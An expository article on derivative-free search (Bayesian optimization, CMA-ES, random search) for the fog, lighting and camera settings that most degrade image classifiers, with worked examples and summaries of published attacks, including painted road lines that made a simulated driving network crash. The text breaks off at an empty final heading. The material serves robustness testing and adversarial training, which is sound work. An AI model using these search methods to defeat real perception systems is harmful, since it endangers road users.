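# Bayesian Optimization and Evolutionary Search for Worst-Case Weather, Lighting and Rendering Conditions

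## Searching for the worst weather, lighting or viewpoint without gradients

Vision models that label images, usually neural networks trained on photographs, can score well on ordinary test photographs but fail when fog thickens, the sun drops low or the camera sits at an unusual height. An engineer can measure a model's average performance over such conditions or search for the one condition that hurts it most. This search is an optimization problem. Most optimization in machine learning follows gradients, but the programs that produce fog, sunlight and viewpoints often don't provide them. The engineer then uses derivative-free search, which relies only on the scores of the settings it tries. Such methods include Bayesian optimization, CMA-ES (the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) and genetic algorithms.

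### The search problem

Take one street scene with a pedestrian 60 metres from the camera, and a renderer, meaning the program that turns a few settings into an image. It may be a full 3D engine or a simple filter laid over a photograph. This one has three perturbation parameters: fog density $\beta$, sun angle $\varphi$ and camera height $h$. Write them together as $p = (\beta, \varphi, h)$, and let $x$ stand for the scene, $y$ for the correct label and $\theta$ for the model's weights. The worst condition is the solution of

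$$\max_{p \in S} \; L(\theta, R(x, p), y)$$

where $R(x,p)$ is the rendered image, $S$ is the allowed range and $L$ is the loss. For a classifier the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. At a probability of 0.9 for "pedestrian" the loss is 0.11, and at 0.1 it is 2.3. Venkatesh, Wong and Kolter, in *Adversarial robustness in discontinuous spaces via alternating sampling & descent*, pose the same problem for camera and light positions around a traffic sign. The number of unknowns is small. An attack on the individual pixels of a 299 by 299 colour image has 268,203 numbers to choose, and this one has three.

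A query means rendering one image from one setting and running the model on it once. A fitness evaluation means scoring one setting, which takes a single query here but thousands if the engineer wants the setting's effect on thousands of images. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under the worst perturbation that a stated attack finds. The definition includes the attack because a weak search misses harmful settings and so overstates robust accuracy. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) used grid search, which tries every combination on a lattice of parameter values, and checked the result with a finer grid of 7,500 settings, which lowered accuracy only slightly. That check is infeasible with many parameters, since ten values for each of 17 parameters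 make $10^{17}$ settings. Robust accuracy is then an upper bound on accuracy under the true worst case, and the size of the gap is unknown.

### Why the range must keep the label true

Without limits the search has an easy and worthless answer, which is to make the fog so dense that nobody could name the object. The physics of fog gives a fair idea of where that happens. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, added fog to real street photographs with a standard optical model. Each pixel becomes

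$$I = C\,t + A\,(1 - t), \qquad t = e^{-\beta \ell}$$

where $C$ is the pixel's colour in clear air, $A$ is the colour of the fog, $\ell$ is the distance to the object and $t$ is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. Visibility is the distance at which $t$ falls to 0.05, or $2.996/\beta$.

At $\beta = 0.02$ per metre, the pedestrian at 60 metres keeps 30% of the original contrast and remains visible. At $\beta = 0.2$, visibility is 15 metres and $t$ is about 0.000006. In an ordinary image with 256 brightness levels, the pedestrian differs from the surrounding fog by less than a hundredth of one level, and rounding removes this difference, so the image no longer contains a pedestrian. A model that gives some other answer has made no mistake, and training on that image would reward guessing. *SynFog* (2024), a synthetic fog dataset for driving, uses coefficients of 0.005,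 0.01 and 0.02, for visibilities of 600, 300 and 150 metres, so 0.02 is a defensible upper end for the example.

The same upper limit does not suit every image, though. At $\beta = 0.1$, a pedestrian 20 metres away keeps 14% of the contrast, and one 60 metres away keeps 0.25%. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, found the same problem with brightness, since brightening makes a dark picture easier to read and a bright one harder. They therefore limited the visible change in the image instead of the parameter. Their measure is zero when the change is invisible or improves the picture, and otherwise equals one minus a standard score of image fidelity. They tested how well about 2,000 people recognised cars in pictures altered in eight ways, and derived a tolerated range for each alteration. For artificial frost, a visible change of up to 0.84 should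 not reduce a model's accuracy.

This is a careful way to set $S$, but the fidelity score only applies to changes that amount, locally, to a weaker signal plus noise. That describes fog fairly well but not a raised camera, so limits on viewpoint need another basis. Venkatesh and colleagues based theirs on the angles a self-driving car would encounter on the road.

Other parameters can change the right answer too. *Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space* (2017) describes an attack on a model that answers questions about rendered scenes of coloured objects. The search often succeeded by changing the colour of the object the question was about. If the question is how many red cubes the scene contains, repainting a cube can change the correct count. On inspection, the original answers were still correct, which the paper attributes to a large weighting constant in the search.

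In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) posed 3D objects at random, allowing any rotation and any position in the camera's view. For the median object, an image classifier got only 3.09% of these poses right. This figure is weak evidence about the conditions in which a deployed camera will operate, because it counts upside-down and distant views along with ordinary ones. Alcorn and colleagues themselves call classifying arbitrary poses an ill-posed task.

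### Why gradients fail

Where a gradient exists, the standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). Despite the name, it climbs here: each step moves the parameters a little in the direction that raises the loss, then pulls back any parameter that has left the allowed range. For weather and viewpoint the derivative has to pass through the model to the pixels, and from the pixels through the renderer to the parameters:

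$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial p} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial I} \cdot \frac{\partial I}{\partial p}$$

The first factor comes almost free with any neural network whose weights are at hand. The second factor is the problem.

Often the renderer is a closed program. *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2018) notes that realistic graphics software cannot differentiate pixel colours with respect to geometry and light. *MeshAdv* (2018) considers a photorealistic renderer whose light and camera settings are also unknown to the attacker. One option is to attack a differentiable substitute and then apply the result to the original renderer. *Spatiotemporal Attacks for Embodied Agents* (2020) did this for a simulator built on OpenGL, a common graphics library. The perturbations still worked on the original renderer, but less well than on the substitute. Another option is finite differences,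 which involves moving each parameter slightly up and down, rendering both images, and dividing the difference in loss by the gap between the two parameter values. This takes two queries per parameter at every step, six in the example, and the gap must be small enough to give a local estimate but large enough to change some pixels.

Other parameters are discrete choices, such as rain or snow, van or bus, or one road texture or another. No small step leads from one option to the next, so these parameters have no gradient. Venkatesh and colleagues give the example of a printed patch's position on an image, which is a whole number of pixels.

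Gradients also fail, more subtly, at edges and shadows. Fast renderers colour each pixel by testing which surface lies at a single point. If the camera rises very slightly, a pedestrian's outline usually crosses no test point, so every pixel still shows the same surface. If it rises a little more, one pixel flips from coat to road. The outline's contribution to the derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the flips. *Modular Primitives for High-Performance Differentiable Rendering* (2020) makes this point about point-sampled visibility, and Pidhorskyi, Simon and colleagues (2024), in *Rasterized Edge Gradients*, call the whole discrete-pixel process "inherently non-differentiable". A shadow's edge behaves the same way when the sun angle changes.

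Slower renderers average over many light paths, and brightness then varies smoothly. Ordinary automatic differentiation, the software technique behind neural-network training, still gets the wrong answer. Suppose that a wall hides a fraction $s$ of a lamp of unit width from some point on the road. The light arriving there is

$$\int_0^1 \mathbf{1}[u > s]\, du = 1 - s$$

so its slope in $s$ is $-1$. Automatic differentiation works inside the integral, where the function is either 0 or 1 and has no slope except at the jump, and it returns 0. Zeng, Cai and Zhao (2025), in *A Survey on Physics-based Differentiable Rendering*, set out the general rule:

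$$\frac{\partial I}{\partial p} = \int \frac{\partial f}{\partial p} \; + \; \int_{\text{edges}} \Delta f \, V \, d\ell$$

Here $f$ is the light arriving along each direction, $\Delta f$ is its jump across an edge, and $V$ is the speed at which the edge moves as the parameter changes. In the lamp example, the first integral is 0 and the second gives the missing $-1$. *A Simple Approach to Differentiable Rendering of SDFs* (Wang et al., 2024) describes derivatives without the edge term as so biased that they are generally unusable.

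*Differentiable Visual Computing* (2019) presents a ray tracer that fixes this problem by sampling the edges explicitly. It covers camera and light parameters, and its demonstrations include a search for adversarial examples. In the running example, sun angle and camera height need a special renderer of this kind. Fog density already has a usable gradient, because the derivative of the fog formula above with respect to $\beta$ is $\ell\, t\,(A - C)$, which anyone with a depth map can compute.

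Even a correct gradient can lead to a poor local maximum. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) rotated and shifted images with a transformation that is differentiable by design, which avoids the gradient problems described above. They found that the loss surface had many low peaks and, on handwritten digits, large flat areas. PGD climbs the nearest peak and stops there. On one set of small photographs, a classifier kept 63% accuracy under PGD but only 3% under grid search. The range of rotation angles that fooled the classifier on a given image had many gaps.

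Pixel attacks behave differently. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several images and found local maxima with nearly equal loss, so almost any of them would do. Engstrom and colleagues suspect that poor local maxima are such an obstacle in their setting because the search has so few parameters. That seems plausible, because the search has only three directions in which to move away from a poor maximum, while a pixel attack has thousands.

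### One image or a whole dataset

The formula so far concerns a single scene. An engineer can solve it separately for each test image and get a different worst setting every time, perhaps fog for one scene and low sun for the next. Or the engineer can look for one setting that does the most damage on average over $n$ images:

$$\max_{p \in S} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta, R(x_i, p), y_i)$$

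A single setting shared by all images can never raise the average loss above what a separate search for each image could reach. For example, fog might make the model fail only on the first of two images, and low sun only on the second. Separate searches would then reduce robust accuracy to zero, but using either condition for both images would leave it at 50%.

Searching separately for the worst setting for each of 5,000 images takes 250,000 queries at fifty queries per image. Searching for one shared setting takes just as many if each of its fifty fitness evaluations uses all 5,000 images. The shared search saves queries only if a sample of the images is enough to score a setting, or if the setting it finds stays useful for a long time. It suits someone who must decide in what weather a fleet may drive, because all the cameras on a street share the same fog.

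How far one bad setting carries over from image to image has to be measured. Liu and colleagues built a single lighting condition that fooled a classifier looking at the same object from several angles. Alcorn and colleagues report that 83% of sampled poses fooled their classifier on all 15 of their four-wheeled vehicles. This is weaker evidence of a shared weakness than it seems, because the classifier failed on most poses anyway. If it failed on 97% of poses for each vehicle, independently of the others, about 63% of poses would fool it on all 15. The comparison is rough, since the 83% and 97% may come from different samples of poses, but it suggests that only part of the 83% comes from a weakness common to the vehicles.

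### Adversarial training

Finding the worst setting can be an end in itself, as a test. It can also be one step in making the model better. Adversarial training chooses the weights that do best when every image arrives in its worst allowed condition:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{p \in S} L(\theta, R(x, p), y) \right]$$

Mądry and colleagues gave this formula its standard form in deep learning, using small pixel changes instead of rendered conditions. The maximum inside the brackets is the inner maximization, the same search as before, and the minimum outside is ordinary training. For each batch of images, the program holds the weights fixed while it searches for bad settings, renders the images under those settings, and takes one gradient step on the weights. The search then starts again, because the old worst settings may no longer be the worst for the new weights.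 In the dataset-wide version, the maximum moves outside the average, and a whole batch or dataset shares one setting.

The weight update treats the rendered image as a fixed input, so it needs no derivative of the renderer. A model can therefore be trained against fog or sunlight even when the search method cannot differentiate them. Mądry and colleagues justify this with Danskin's theorem, a result about differentiating a maximum, which assumes that the search has found a true maximizer. If the search is too weak to find one, training lowers the loss on bad conditions while worse ones remain. Because the search must be repeated throughout training, the attack used there is generally weaker than the one used in testing. *Affine-Invariant Robust Training* (2020), for instance, uses grid search only to test finished models.

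### Random search

The simplest inner search is random search, which draws settings independently from the allowed range, usually uniformly, scores each one and keeps the worst. With $k$ draws it is called worst-of-k. *Affine-Invariant Robust Training* takes the first setting that changes the predicted label, or the one with the highest loss if none does. Engstrom and colleagues trained with ten draws per image. Random search tolerates jumps in the loss, handles discrete choices without special treatment, and can run all $k$ images through the model at once. The number of draws it needs depends on how much of the range is harmful.

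Random search needs numerical bounds, and its results depend on the scale the engineer chooses for each parameter. Suppose visibility ranges from 150 to 1,000 metres. If the program draws $\beta$ uniformly, half the images have a visibility below about 260 metres. If it draws visibility uniformly, half have a visibility above 575 metres, and thick fog becomes rare. Two experiments that both report "random search over fog" can therefore differ a good deal in strength.

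A more complex method is worth using only if it beats random search with the same number of queries. Random search leaves room for improvement because it discards every score except the highest. Alcorn and colleagues noticed in early runs that an object's distance from the camera strongly affected the classifier. In one variant, they rendered ten random poses at each of 30 distances, then used the scores to narrow the search, making a second round of random draws between the two most damaging distances.

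## How Bayesian optimization chooses the next query

Alcorn and colleagues looked at early scores and narrowed the range of one parameter, once. Bayesian optimization does something similar after every query, for all the parameters together. A statistical model predicts the score of every untried setting, with a margin of error. A formula called the acquisition function combines the prediction and the margin into one number that estimates how useful it would be to query that setting. The program renders the setting with the highest number, scores it, updates the model and repeats the process. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) describes the usual first step, which is to score a batch of settings, often drawn at random, to give the model its initial data.

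### A distribution over functions

Let $f(p)$ be the score of setting $p$, which for a single scene is the loss $L(\theta, R(x,p), y)$. Before rendering anything, the engineer believes that the loss is probably moderate and that two nearly identical fog densities probably give nearly identical losses. A Gaussian process expresses such beliefs as a probability distribution over functions.

A Gaussian process gives the scores at any finite list of settings a joint normal distribution. The score at each setting follows a bell curve, and scores at neighbouring settings are strongly correlated, so a high score at one makes a high score at the other likely. A random draw of the scores at a few hundred closely spaced settings looks like a smooth curve, and each draw gives a different curve. Scoring a setting eliminates every curve that misses the observed value, and the predictions come from the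 curves that remain.

The kernel is the function that fixes how strongly two settings are correlated. A common choice is

$$k(p, p') = v \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i} \frac{(p_i - p'_i)^2}{\lambda_i^2}\right)$$

where $v$ is the variance of the score at a single setting and $\lambda_i$ is the length scale of parameter $i$. Two settings that differ by one length scale in one parameter have a correlation of 0.61. At two length scales the correlation is 0.14, and at three it is 0.01. A short length scale therefore describes a loss that changes quickly with the parameter, and a very long one describes a parameter that hardly matters.

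Programs usually choose the length scales that make the observed scores most probable. Frazier warns that this sometimes gives unreasonable values, such as length scales that make the function vary far too quickly, and describes adding a prior distribution that favours sensible values. The Matérn kernel, a common alternative, has an extra parameter that controls how rough the curves are.

After $n$ queries, the score at a new setting $p$ again has a normal distribution, called the posterior. Its mean and variance are

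$$\mu(p) = m + \mathbf{k}^\top K^{-1}(\mathbf{f} - m\mathbf{1}), \qquad \sigma^2(p) = k(p,p) - \mathbf{k}^\top K^{-1}\mathbf{k}$$

Here $m$ is the mean before any query, $\mathbf{f}$ lists the $n$ scores, $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of $n$ ones, $K$ is the $n \times n$ table of kernel values between the scored settings, and $\mathbf{k}$ lists the kernel values between $p$ and each of them. The predicted score is $m$ plus a weighted sum of the differences between the past scores and $m$, with the weights given by $\mathbf{k}^\top K^{-1}$. The variance is close to $v$ far from any scored setting and falls to zero at the scored settings. For a fixed kernel, it depends only on which settings were queried, not on their scores.

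### Two acquisition rules

Practical rules for choosing the next query combine the model's predicted mean and variance. A rule that uses only the mean queries the setting with the highest predicted loss. *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues, 2009) calls this "too greedy too soon", because it tends to get stuck in shallow local maxima. A rule that uses only the variance maps the whole range evenly, so it uses many queries where the loss is plainly low.

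Expected improvement comes from a thought experiment. Suppose that one query is left, and that the engineer must then report the worst setting found. If the highest loss so far is $f^*$, a query at $p$ gains $f(p) - f^*$ when that is positive and nothing otherwise. The average gain under the posterior has a closed form:

$$\mathrm{EI}(p) = (\mu - f^*)\,G(z) + \sigma\, g(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu - f^*}{\sigma}$$

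where $g$ is the standard normal density and $G(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$.

The upper confidence bound is simpler. It scores each setting by an optimistic guess,

$$\mathrm{UCB}(p) = \mu(p) + \kappa\,\sigma(p)$$

and the engineer chooses $\kappa$. Srinivas and colleagues let it grow slowly with the number of queries, which allows them to prove bounds on how far the search falls short of the maximum. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) shows the two rules on the same curve. Expected improvement abandons one region as soon as an improvement there looks very unlikely, while the upper confidence bound goes on exploring it.

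Maximizing either rule is itself a search, but it takes little compute because it needs no rendering. This search can use gradients even when the renderer is not differentiable, because the formulas for $\mu$ and $\sigma$ have derivatives.

### One step by hand

Suppose the only perturbation parameter is a brightness factor between 0.2 and 1, which multiplies every pixel of the pedestrian scene. Three queries have returned a loss of 1.9 at brightness 0.2, 2.0 at 0.4 and 0.2 at 1.0. In terms of the probability that the classifier gives to "pedestrian", these are 15%, 14% and 82%. Take a prior mean of 1, a variance of 1 and a length scale of 0.2, and compare two candidates, 0.3 and 0.7. The kernel values between the scored settings are

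$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.607 & 0.0003 \\ 0.607 & 1 & 0.011 \\ 0.0003 & 0.011 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

For brightness 0.3, the kernel values with the three scored settings are 0.882, 0.882 and 0.002, and multiplying by $K^{-1}$ gives the weights 0.549, 0.549 and −0.004. The past scores depart from the prior mean by 0.9, 1.0 and −0.8, so

$$\mu(0.3) = 1 + 0.549(0.9) + 0.549(1.0) - 0.004(-0.8) = 2.05$$

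and the variance is $1 - 0.97 = 0.03$. For brightness 0.7, the kernel values are 0.044, 0.325 and 0.325, and the weights are −0.239, 0.466 and 0.320. The weight on the darkest setting is negative because, given the score at 0.4, a lower score at 0.2 suggests a curve that is rising towards 0.7. The mean comes to 1.00 and the variance to 0.76.

| Brightness | Mean | Standard deviation | Expected improvement | Upper confidence bound, $\kappa = 2$ |
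|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.05 | 0.17 | 0.096 | 2.40 |
| 0.7 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.053 | 2.73 |

Expected improvement picks 0.3 and the upper confidence bound picks 0.7. A query at 0.3 has a 61% chance of exceeding the current worst loss of 2.0, though probably by little, while a query at 0.7 has only a 12% chance but would exceed it by more if it succeeded. With $\kappa$ below about 1.5, the upper confidence bound would also pick 0.3, so the disagreement depends as much on the value of $\kappa$ as on the choice of rule. The theorem of Srinivas and colleagues would set $\kappa$ to about 4.5 for the fourth query, given 100 possible settings and a 10% chance that the guarantee fails.

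The length scale matters even more. With a length scale of 0.05 instead of 0.2, the same three scores give the two candidates means of 1.26 and 1.00 and standard deviations of 0.98 and 1.00. Both candidates and most of the range then look almost unexplored, so the search uses little more information than random search does.

### Discrete choices, noisy scores and jumps

The kernel above depends on the distance between settings, but discrete choices often have no natural distance between them. If the engineer codes rain as 1, snow as 2 and hail as 3, the model treats snow as halfway between rain and hail. The usual remedy is a mixed kernel, which multiplies the kernel for the continuous parameters by a factor for the discrete one. This factor is 1 when two settings share an option and a smaller number $\rho$ when they don't. With $\rho = 0.5$, a loss one unit above the prior mean in rain raises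 the prediction for snow, at the same sun angle and camera height, by half a unit. The program can estimate $\rho$ from the scores.

Mixed kernels fix the model's predictions, but the acquisition function is still harder to maximize because the program has to maximize it separately for each combination of options. This is easy for three kinds of weather but not for five choices with ten options each, which give 100,000 combinations. Whole-number parameters, such as the pixel position of a patch, have meaningful distances between values but can't take fractional values. For these parameters, the kernel can round its inputs first, so that the model treats two proposals that render the same image as the same setting.

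Scores are noisy when they are averages over a sample of images, or when the renderer traces light paths at random. If the loss varies between images with a standard deviation of 1.5, and each fitness evaluation averages 25 freshly drawn images, the score has a standard error of 0.3. Without a noise term, the model fits these errors by passing exactly through every score. Adding the noise variance, here 0.09, to each diagonal entry of $K$ prevents this. In the brightness example, it lowers the prediction at 0.3 from 2.05 to 1.99 and widens its standard deviation from 0.17 to 0.29.

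Expected improvement also needs a change, because the highest observed score may be high only because of noise. Frazier notes that a common substitute for $f^*$ is the highest posterior mean among the settings already scored. The noise term assumes that errors are independent from one query to the next. If the engineer reuses the same 25 images throughout, the scores contain no independent noise, but the search may settle on a condition that is bad mainly for those 25. Frazier also describes methods that model the score of each setting on each image and choose the next setting and image together. These methods apply directly to the dataset-wide search for one shared condition, and can do substantially better than scoring every setting on the full set.

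Sudden jumps in the loss are harder to model. Suppose the loss is 0.1 at one brightness and 2.3 at a brightness only 0.02 higher. Under the kernel of the worked example, the difference between the losses at two brightnesses this close has a standard deviation of 0.1, so the jump is 22 standard deviations. Smooth curves with that length scale don't fit this jump well. The program can fit both scores by shortening the length scale, but the kernel applies the same length scale everywhere, so the model can no longer predict across the parts of the range where the loss changes slowly.

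*Comparison of High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization Algorithms on BBOB* (2023) lists this uniformity and too much exploration among the main weaknesses of a single global model. Trust regions address both. A trust region is a box around the best setting found so far. The program fits a separate model for that box and searches only inside it. In the procedure described by *Rethinking Trust Region Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions* (2026), the box grows after a run of successful rounds and shrinks after a run of failures. Once it becomes too small, the program discards its model and starts a new one. The original version of the method, from *Scalable Global Optimization via Local Bayesian Optimization* (2019), keeps several boxes at once and gives more queries to the promising ones.

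A box covering thick fog can have short length scales while one covering clear air has long ones. A jump that runs through a box still degrades the model there. The boxes also share no information, and *Large-Scale Bayesian Optimisation Using Uncertainty-Calibrated Product-of-Experts Gaussian Process Models with Trust Regions* (2026) lists this lack of consistency between local models as an unsolved problem.

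### Painted lines on a simulated road

Engineers can sometimes remove a jump by changing the score. In *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, Boloor, Garimella and colleagues (2019) used CARLA, an open driving simulator, to search for black lines painted on the road that would cause a simulated car to crash. Their main target was a neural network that had learned to steer from camera images by imitating human drivers. A single line had two parameters, position and rotation. Two parallel lines had a third, the gap between them, and two independent lines had four.

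Scoring a run only by whether the car crashes doesn't show which harmless lines nearly caused a crash. Boloor and colleagues therefore tried three continuous scores: the sum of the steering angles while the lines are in view, the distance between the car's path and its normal path, and the sum of the absolute differences from its normal steering. They used a Matérn kernel, set its parameters with 400 random runs, and then used expected improvement to choose 600 more.

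The results depended heavily on which score the search maximized. On a straight road, 99% of the 600 chosen runs were safe when the search maximized the steering sum, but only 22.7% were safe when it maximized the absolute difference. In right turns, maximizing the absolute difference left no run safe, and 95.2% ended in a collision. The steering sum did badly because the driving network often recovered from a swerve by steering the other way, and the two movements cancel in the sum, while the absolute difference counts both. The search deliberately concentrated on these lines, and many were probably similar, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often an arbitrary mark on the road would cause a crash.

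Each run took 20 to 40 seconds, so 1,000 sequential runs take 6 to 11 hours. Boloor and colleagues say a full grid for two independent lines would need 12,960 runs, which would take three to six days at that speed. Their own estimate of 45 days doesn't fit the stated time per run. They report that Bayesian optimization found more distinct successful patterns within 1,000 runs than random or grid search.

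In one set of Boloor and colleagues' right-turn experiments, the successful pairs of parallel lines had rotations between 90 and 115 degrees, while the gap between the lines mattered only slightly. A kernel with a separate length scale for each parameter could learn this difference, but the kernel they give has a single length scale for all the parameters.

A follow-up by an overlapping team, *Finding Adversarial Examples for Simulated Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Boloor and colleagues, 2020), replaces Bayesian optimization with gradient-based search. The team pasted painted rectangles onto recorded video frames using a differentiable formula, and used the simulator mainly to record the frames and test the results. Across 40 driving scenarios with 4 to 35 parameters, they report stronger attacks than Bayesian optimization with about a tenth of the simulator runs. Their method needs the driving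 network's weights and a perturbation simple enough to imitate by pasting. Paint on a flat road qualifies, but a change of sun angle would be much harder to imitate because it moves every shadow.

### Why few parameters and costly queries

Frazier's 2018 rule of thumb is that most successful applications of Bayesian optimization have at most 20 parameters and a limit of a few hundred evaluations, each taking minutes or hours. The method suits slow evaluations because choosing each query also takes time. The time needed to compute the posterior exactly grows with the cube of the number of scores, so going from 100 scores to 1,000 multiplies the work by a thousand. This overhead hardly matters when each query is a 30-second driving run. But when a fog filter and a small classifier together take a few milliseconds, random search could try many settings in the time Bayesian optimization takes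 to choose one. Adversarial training incurs the overhead again with every new search.

Bayesian optimization normally chooses one query at a time, while random search can run all its images through the model together. Some variants choose a whole batch, and Frazier mentions batches of up to 128, but the program then has to pick the batch before any of its images have been scored.

The number of parameters is limited because settings get farther apart as parameters are added. If every parameter is rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and has a length scale of 0.5, the average squared distance between two random settings of three parameters is 0.5. At that distance the kernel gives a correlation of 0.37, so each score carries some information about much of the range. With 60 parameters, the average squared distance is 10 and the correlation is about two in a billion. Almost every untried setting then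 has the same prediction and the same variance, so the acquisition function cannot distinguish them. The street scene's three parameters are far below this limit, which attacks on pixels greatly exceed.

### A small grid stretched over an image

Shukla, Willmott and colleagues (2019), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Bayesian Optimization*, apply the method to pixels with an attack called Bayes-Attack. ResNet50, a standard image classifier, takes 224 by 224 colour images, so searching every pixel value would involve 150,528 unknowns. Because neighbouring pixels tend to need similar changes, Bayes-Attack searches a coarse grid of at most 18 by 18 cells in three colours, or 972 numbers. For each query, it copies each cell's value to a block about 12 pixels wide, clips every change to at most 0.05 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and adds the result to the image. The score is the log-probability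 of the most likely wrong label minus that of the right one, so the attack succeeds when the score is positive.

The test used 10,000 correctly classified photographs and allowed 200 queries for each. Bayes-Attack fooled ResNet50 on 74.2% of them, with an average of 17 queries per success. The next best method, a local search over discrete pixel changes, reached 72.3% with an average of 79 queries. On another classifier, Inception-v3, the success rates were 81.6% and 70.8%. With more than 1,000 queries, two of the other methods did better than Bayes-Attack.

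The Gaussian process may not explain much of this success. The attack begins with five random queries and the median success took six, so at least half of the successes needed at most one query guided by the Gaussian process. The random starting values are also so large that clipping pushes about 96% of them to the maximum change, which makes each starting pattern a patchwork of mostly full-strength blocks. Such patterns may be harmful with little or no optimization. A random search over the same grid would settle the question, but the main comparison doesn't include one.

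In smaller tests on handwritten digits, searching over most coarse grids worked better than searching over all 784 pixels, although a grid of nine cells was too coarse to succeed often. Copying each cell's value to its pixels worked about as well as using a neural network trained to turn a few numbers into an image. The same method applies to any perturbation that varies smoothly across the picture. A patchy fog layer could have one density per grid cell instead of one per pixel.

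### The old limit in recent work

Even 972 numbers is well beyond 20, and Bayes-Attack fitted a separate length scale for each from at most 200 scores. Recent papers suggest that choices like this one were partly responsible for the trouble in high dimensions. Tang, Muthyala and Paulson (2026), in *Isotropic Gaussian Processes Improve Vanilla Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions*, replaced the separate length scales with a single shared one and changed nothing else. The simpler model often did better. The problem they identify is that a few scores barely constrain many length scales, and it appeared even when the parameters differed in importance.

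A second change is to make the length scales longer. In the 60-parameter example above, the correlation vanished because distances grew while the length scale stayed at 0.5. If the length scale grows with the square root of the number of parameters, to about 2.2, the correlation returns to 0.37. Doumont, Christie and colleagues (2026), in *BO-Arena*, tested an ordinary Gaussian process with a prior that favours such growth, combined with a variant of expected improvement. Their six problems had between 60 and 6,392 continuous parameters, and most methods had 1,000 queries. Adding trust regions to this method did not improve results on the problems they show, and they doubt that current evidence favours any more complicated model. They also avoided the cubic growth in computing time by fitting the model to only the latest 100 scores, and it remained competitive on runs of about 20,000 queries.

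So 20 parameters is no longer a hard limit. It is less clear how far the new results apply to vision models, because none of the six problems is an attack on an image classifier and all the parameters are continuous. On a further set of artificial test functions, Doumont and colleagues found that a different method performed best each time, by a wide margin.

Good performance with thousands of parameters is also weaker evidence that a search has found the worst setting than good performance with three. *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2025) reports that a modified linear model rivals the most sophisticated methods, even though such a model cannot represent many separate peaks. Its success suggests that, with few queries and many parameters, most of the gain comes from finding a direction that generally makes the classifier perform worse and following it.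 That may be enough to show that a classifier can fail, but it gives little assurance that no worse setting remains.

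## How CMA-ES and genetic algorithms search

Bayesian optimization fits a model of the loss and queries the settings that look promising under the model. Evolutionary methods work without such a model. They score a group of settings, called a population, drop the less harmful ones and generate new settings from the rest. Each round is called a generation. CMA-ES draws new settings from a normal distribution, which suits continuous parameters such as fog density. A genetic algorithm recombines parts of existing settings, so it can also handle discrete choices and ordered lists.

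### One generation of CMA-ES

Three quantities describe the cloud that CMA-ES samples from. The mean $\mathbf{m}$ is its centre, the step size $\sigma$ sets its overall width, and the covariance matrix $C$ sets its shape, which can be round, stretched or tilted. (In the previous section $\sigma$ stood for a margin of error.) The formulas below come from *The CMA Evolution Strategy* (Hansen, 2016), a tutorial by one of the method's inventors. He writes them for minimization, so the ranking here is reversed, from highest loss to lowest.

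The program first draws $P$ settings:

$$p_k = \mathbf{m} + \sigma\, \mathbf{y}_k, \qquad \mathbf{y}_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, C)$$

The default population size for $d$ parameters is $P = 4 + \lfloor 3 \ln d \rfloor$, which gives 6 for two parameters, 7 for three and 12 for 17. After rendering and scoring all $P$ settings, the program ranks them and averages the steps of the more harmful half:

$$\bar{\mathbf{y}} = \sum_{i=1}^{\lfloor P/2 \rfloor} w_i\, \mathbf{y}_{(i)}, \qquad w_i \propto \ln\frac{P+1}{2} - \ln i, \qquad \mathbf{m} \leftarrow \mathbf{m} + \sigma\, \bar{\mathbf{y}}$$

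Here $\mathbf{y}_{(i)}$ is the step that led to the $i$-th highest loss, and the weights $w_i$ add up to 1.

The step size depends on how the mean has moved over several generations. If successive moves point the same way, the search could have covered the distance in fewer, longer steps, so $\sigma$ should grow. If they cancel each other out, the search is hopping back and forth around a peak and $\sigma$ should shrink. The program keeps a fading sum of past moves, called an evolution path, and compares its length with the length $E$ that it would have on average if the ranking were random:

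$$\mathbf{a} \leftarrow (1-c_a)\,\mathbf{a} + \sqrt{c_a(2-c_a)M}\; C^{-1/2}\,\bar{\mathbf{y}}, \qquad \sigma \leftarrow \sigma \exp\left(\frac{c_a}{D}\left(\frac{\lVert \mathbf{a} \rVert}{E} - 1\right)\right)$$

where $M = 1/\sum w_i^2$, $c_a$ sets how fast old moves fade and $D$ damps the change. A second path $\mathbf{b}$, which leaves out the factor $C^{-1/2}$, helps to update the shape:

$$\mathbf{b} \leftarrow (1-c_b)\,\mathbf{b} + \sqrt{c_b(2-c_b)M}\;\bar{\mathbf{y}}$$

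$$C \leftarrow (1 - c_1 - c_2)\,C + c_1\, \mathbf{b}\mathbf{b}^\top + c_2 \sum_i w_i\, \mathbf{y}_{(i)}\mathbf{y}_{(i)}^\top$$

The last term stretches the cloud along the steps that have just done well. Because $\mathbf{y}\mathbf{y}^\top$ is the same for a step and its opposite, this term can't distinguish steady progress from zigzagging. The path term can, because opposite steps cancel in $\mathbf{b}$ before the program computes $\mathbf{b}\mathbf{b}^\top$. Hansen finds the path term most useful in small populations and the last term most useful in large ones.

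All the constants have default values that depend only on $d$ and $P$. The current default also gives negative weights to the less harmful half of the settings, which narrows the cloud in the directions where those settings lay. The version here omits the negative weights, as does the code printed in the tutorial.

### Six samples of fog and sun

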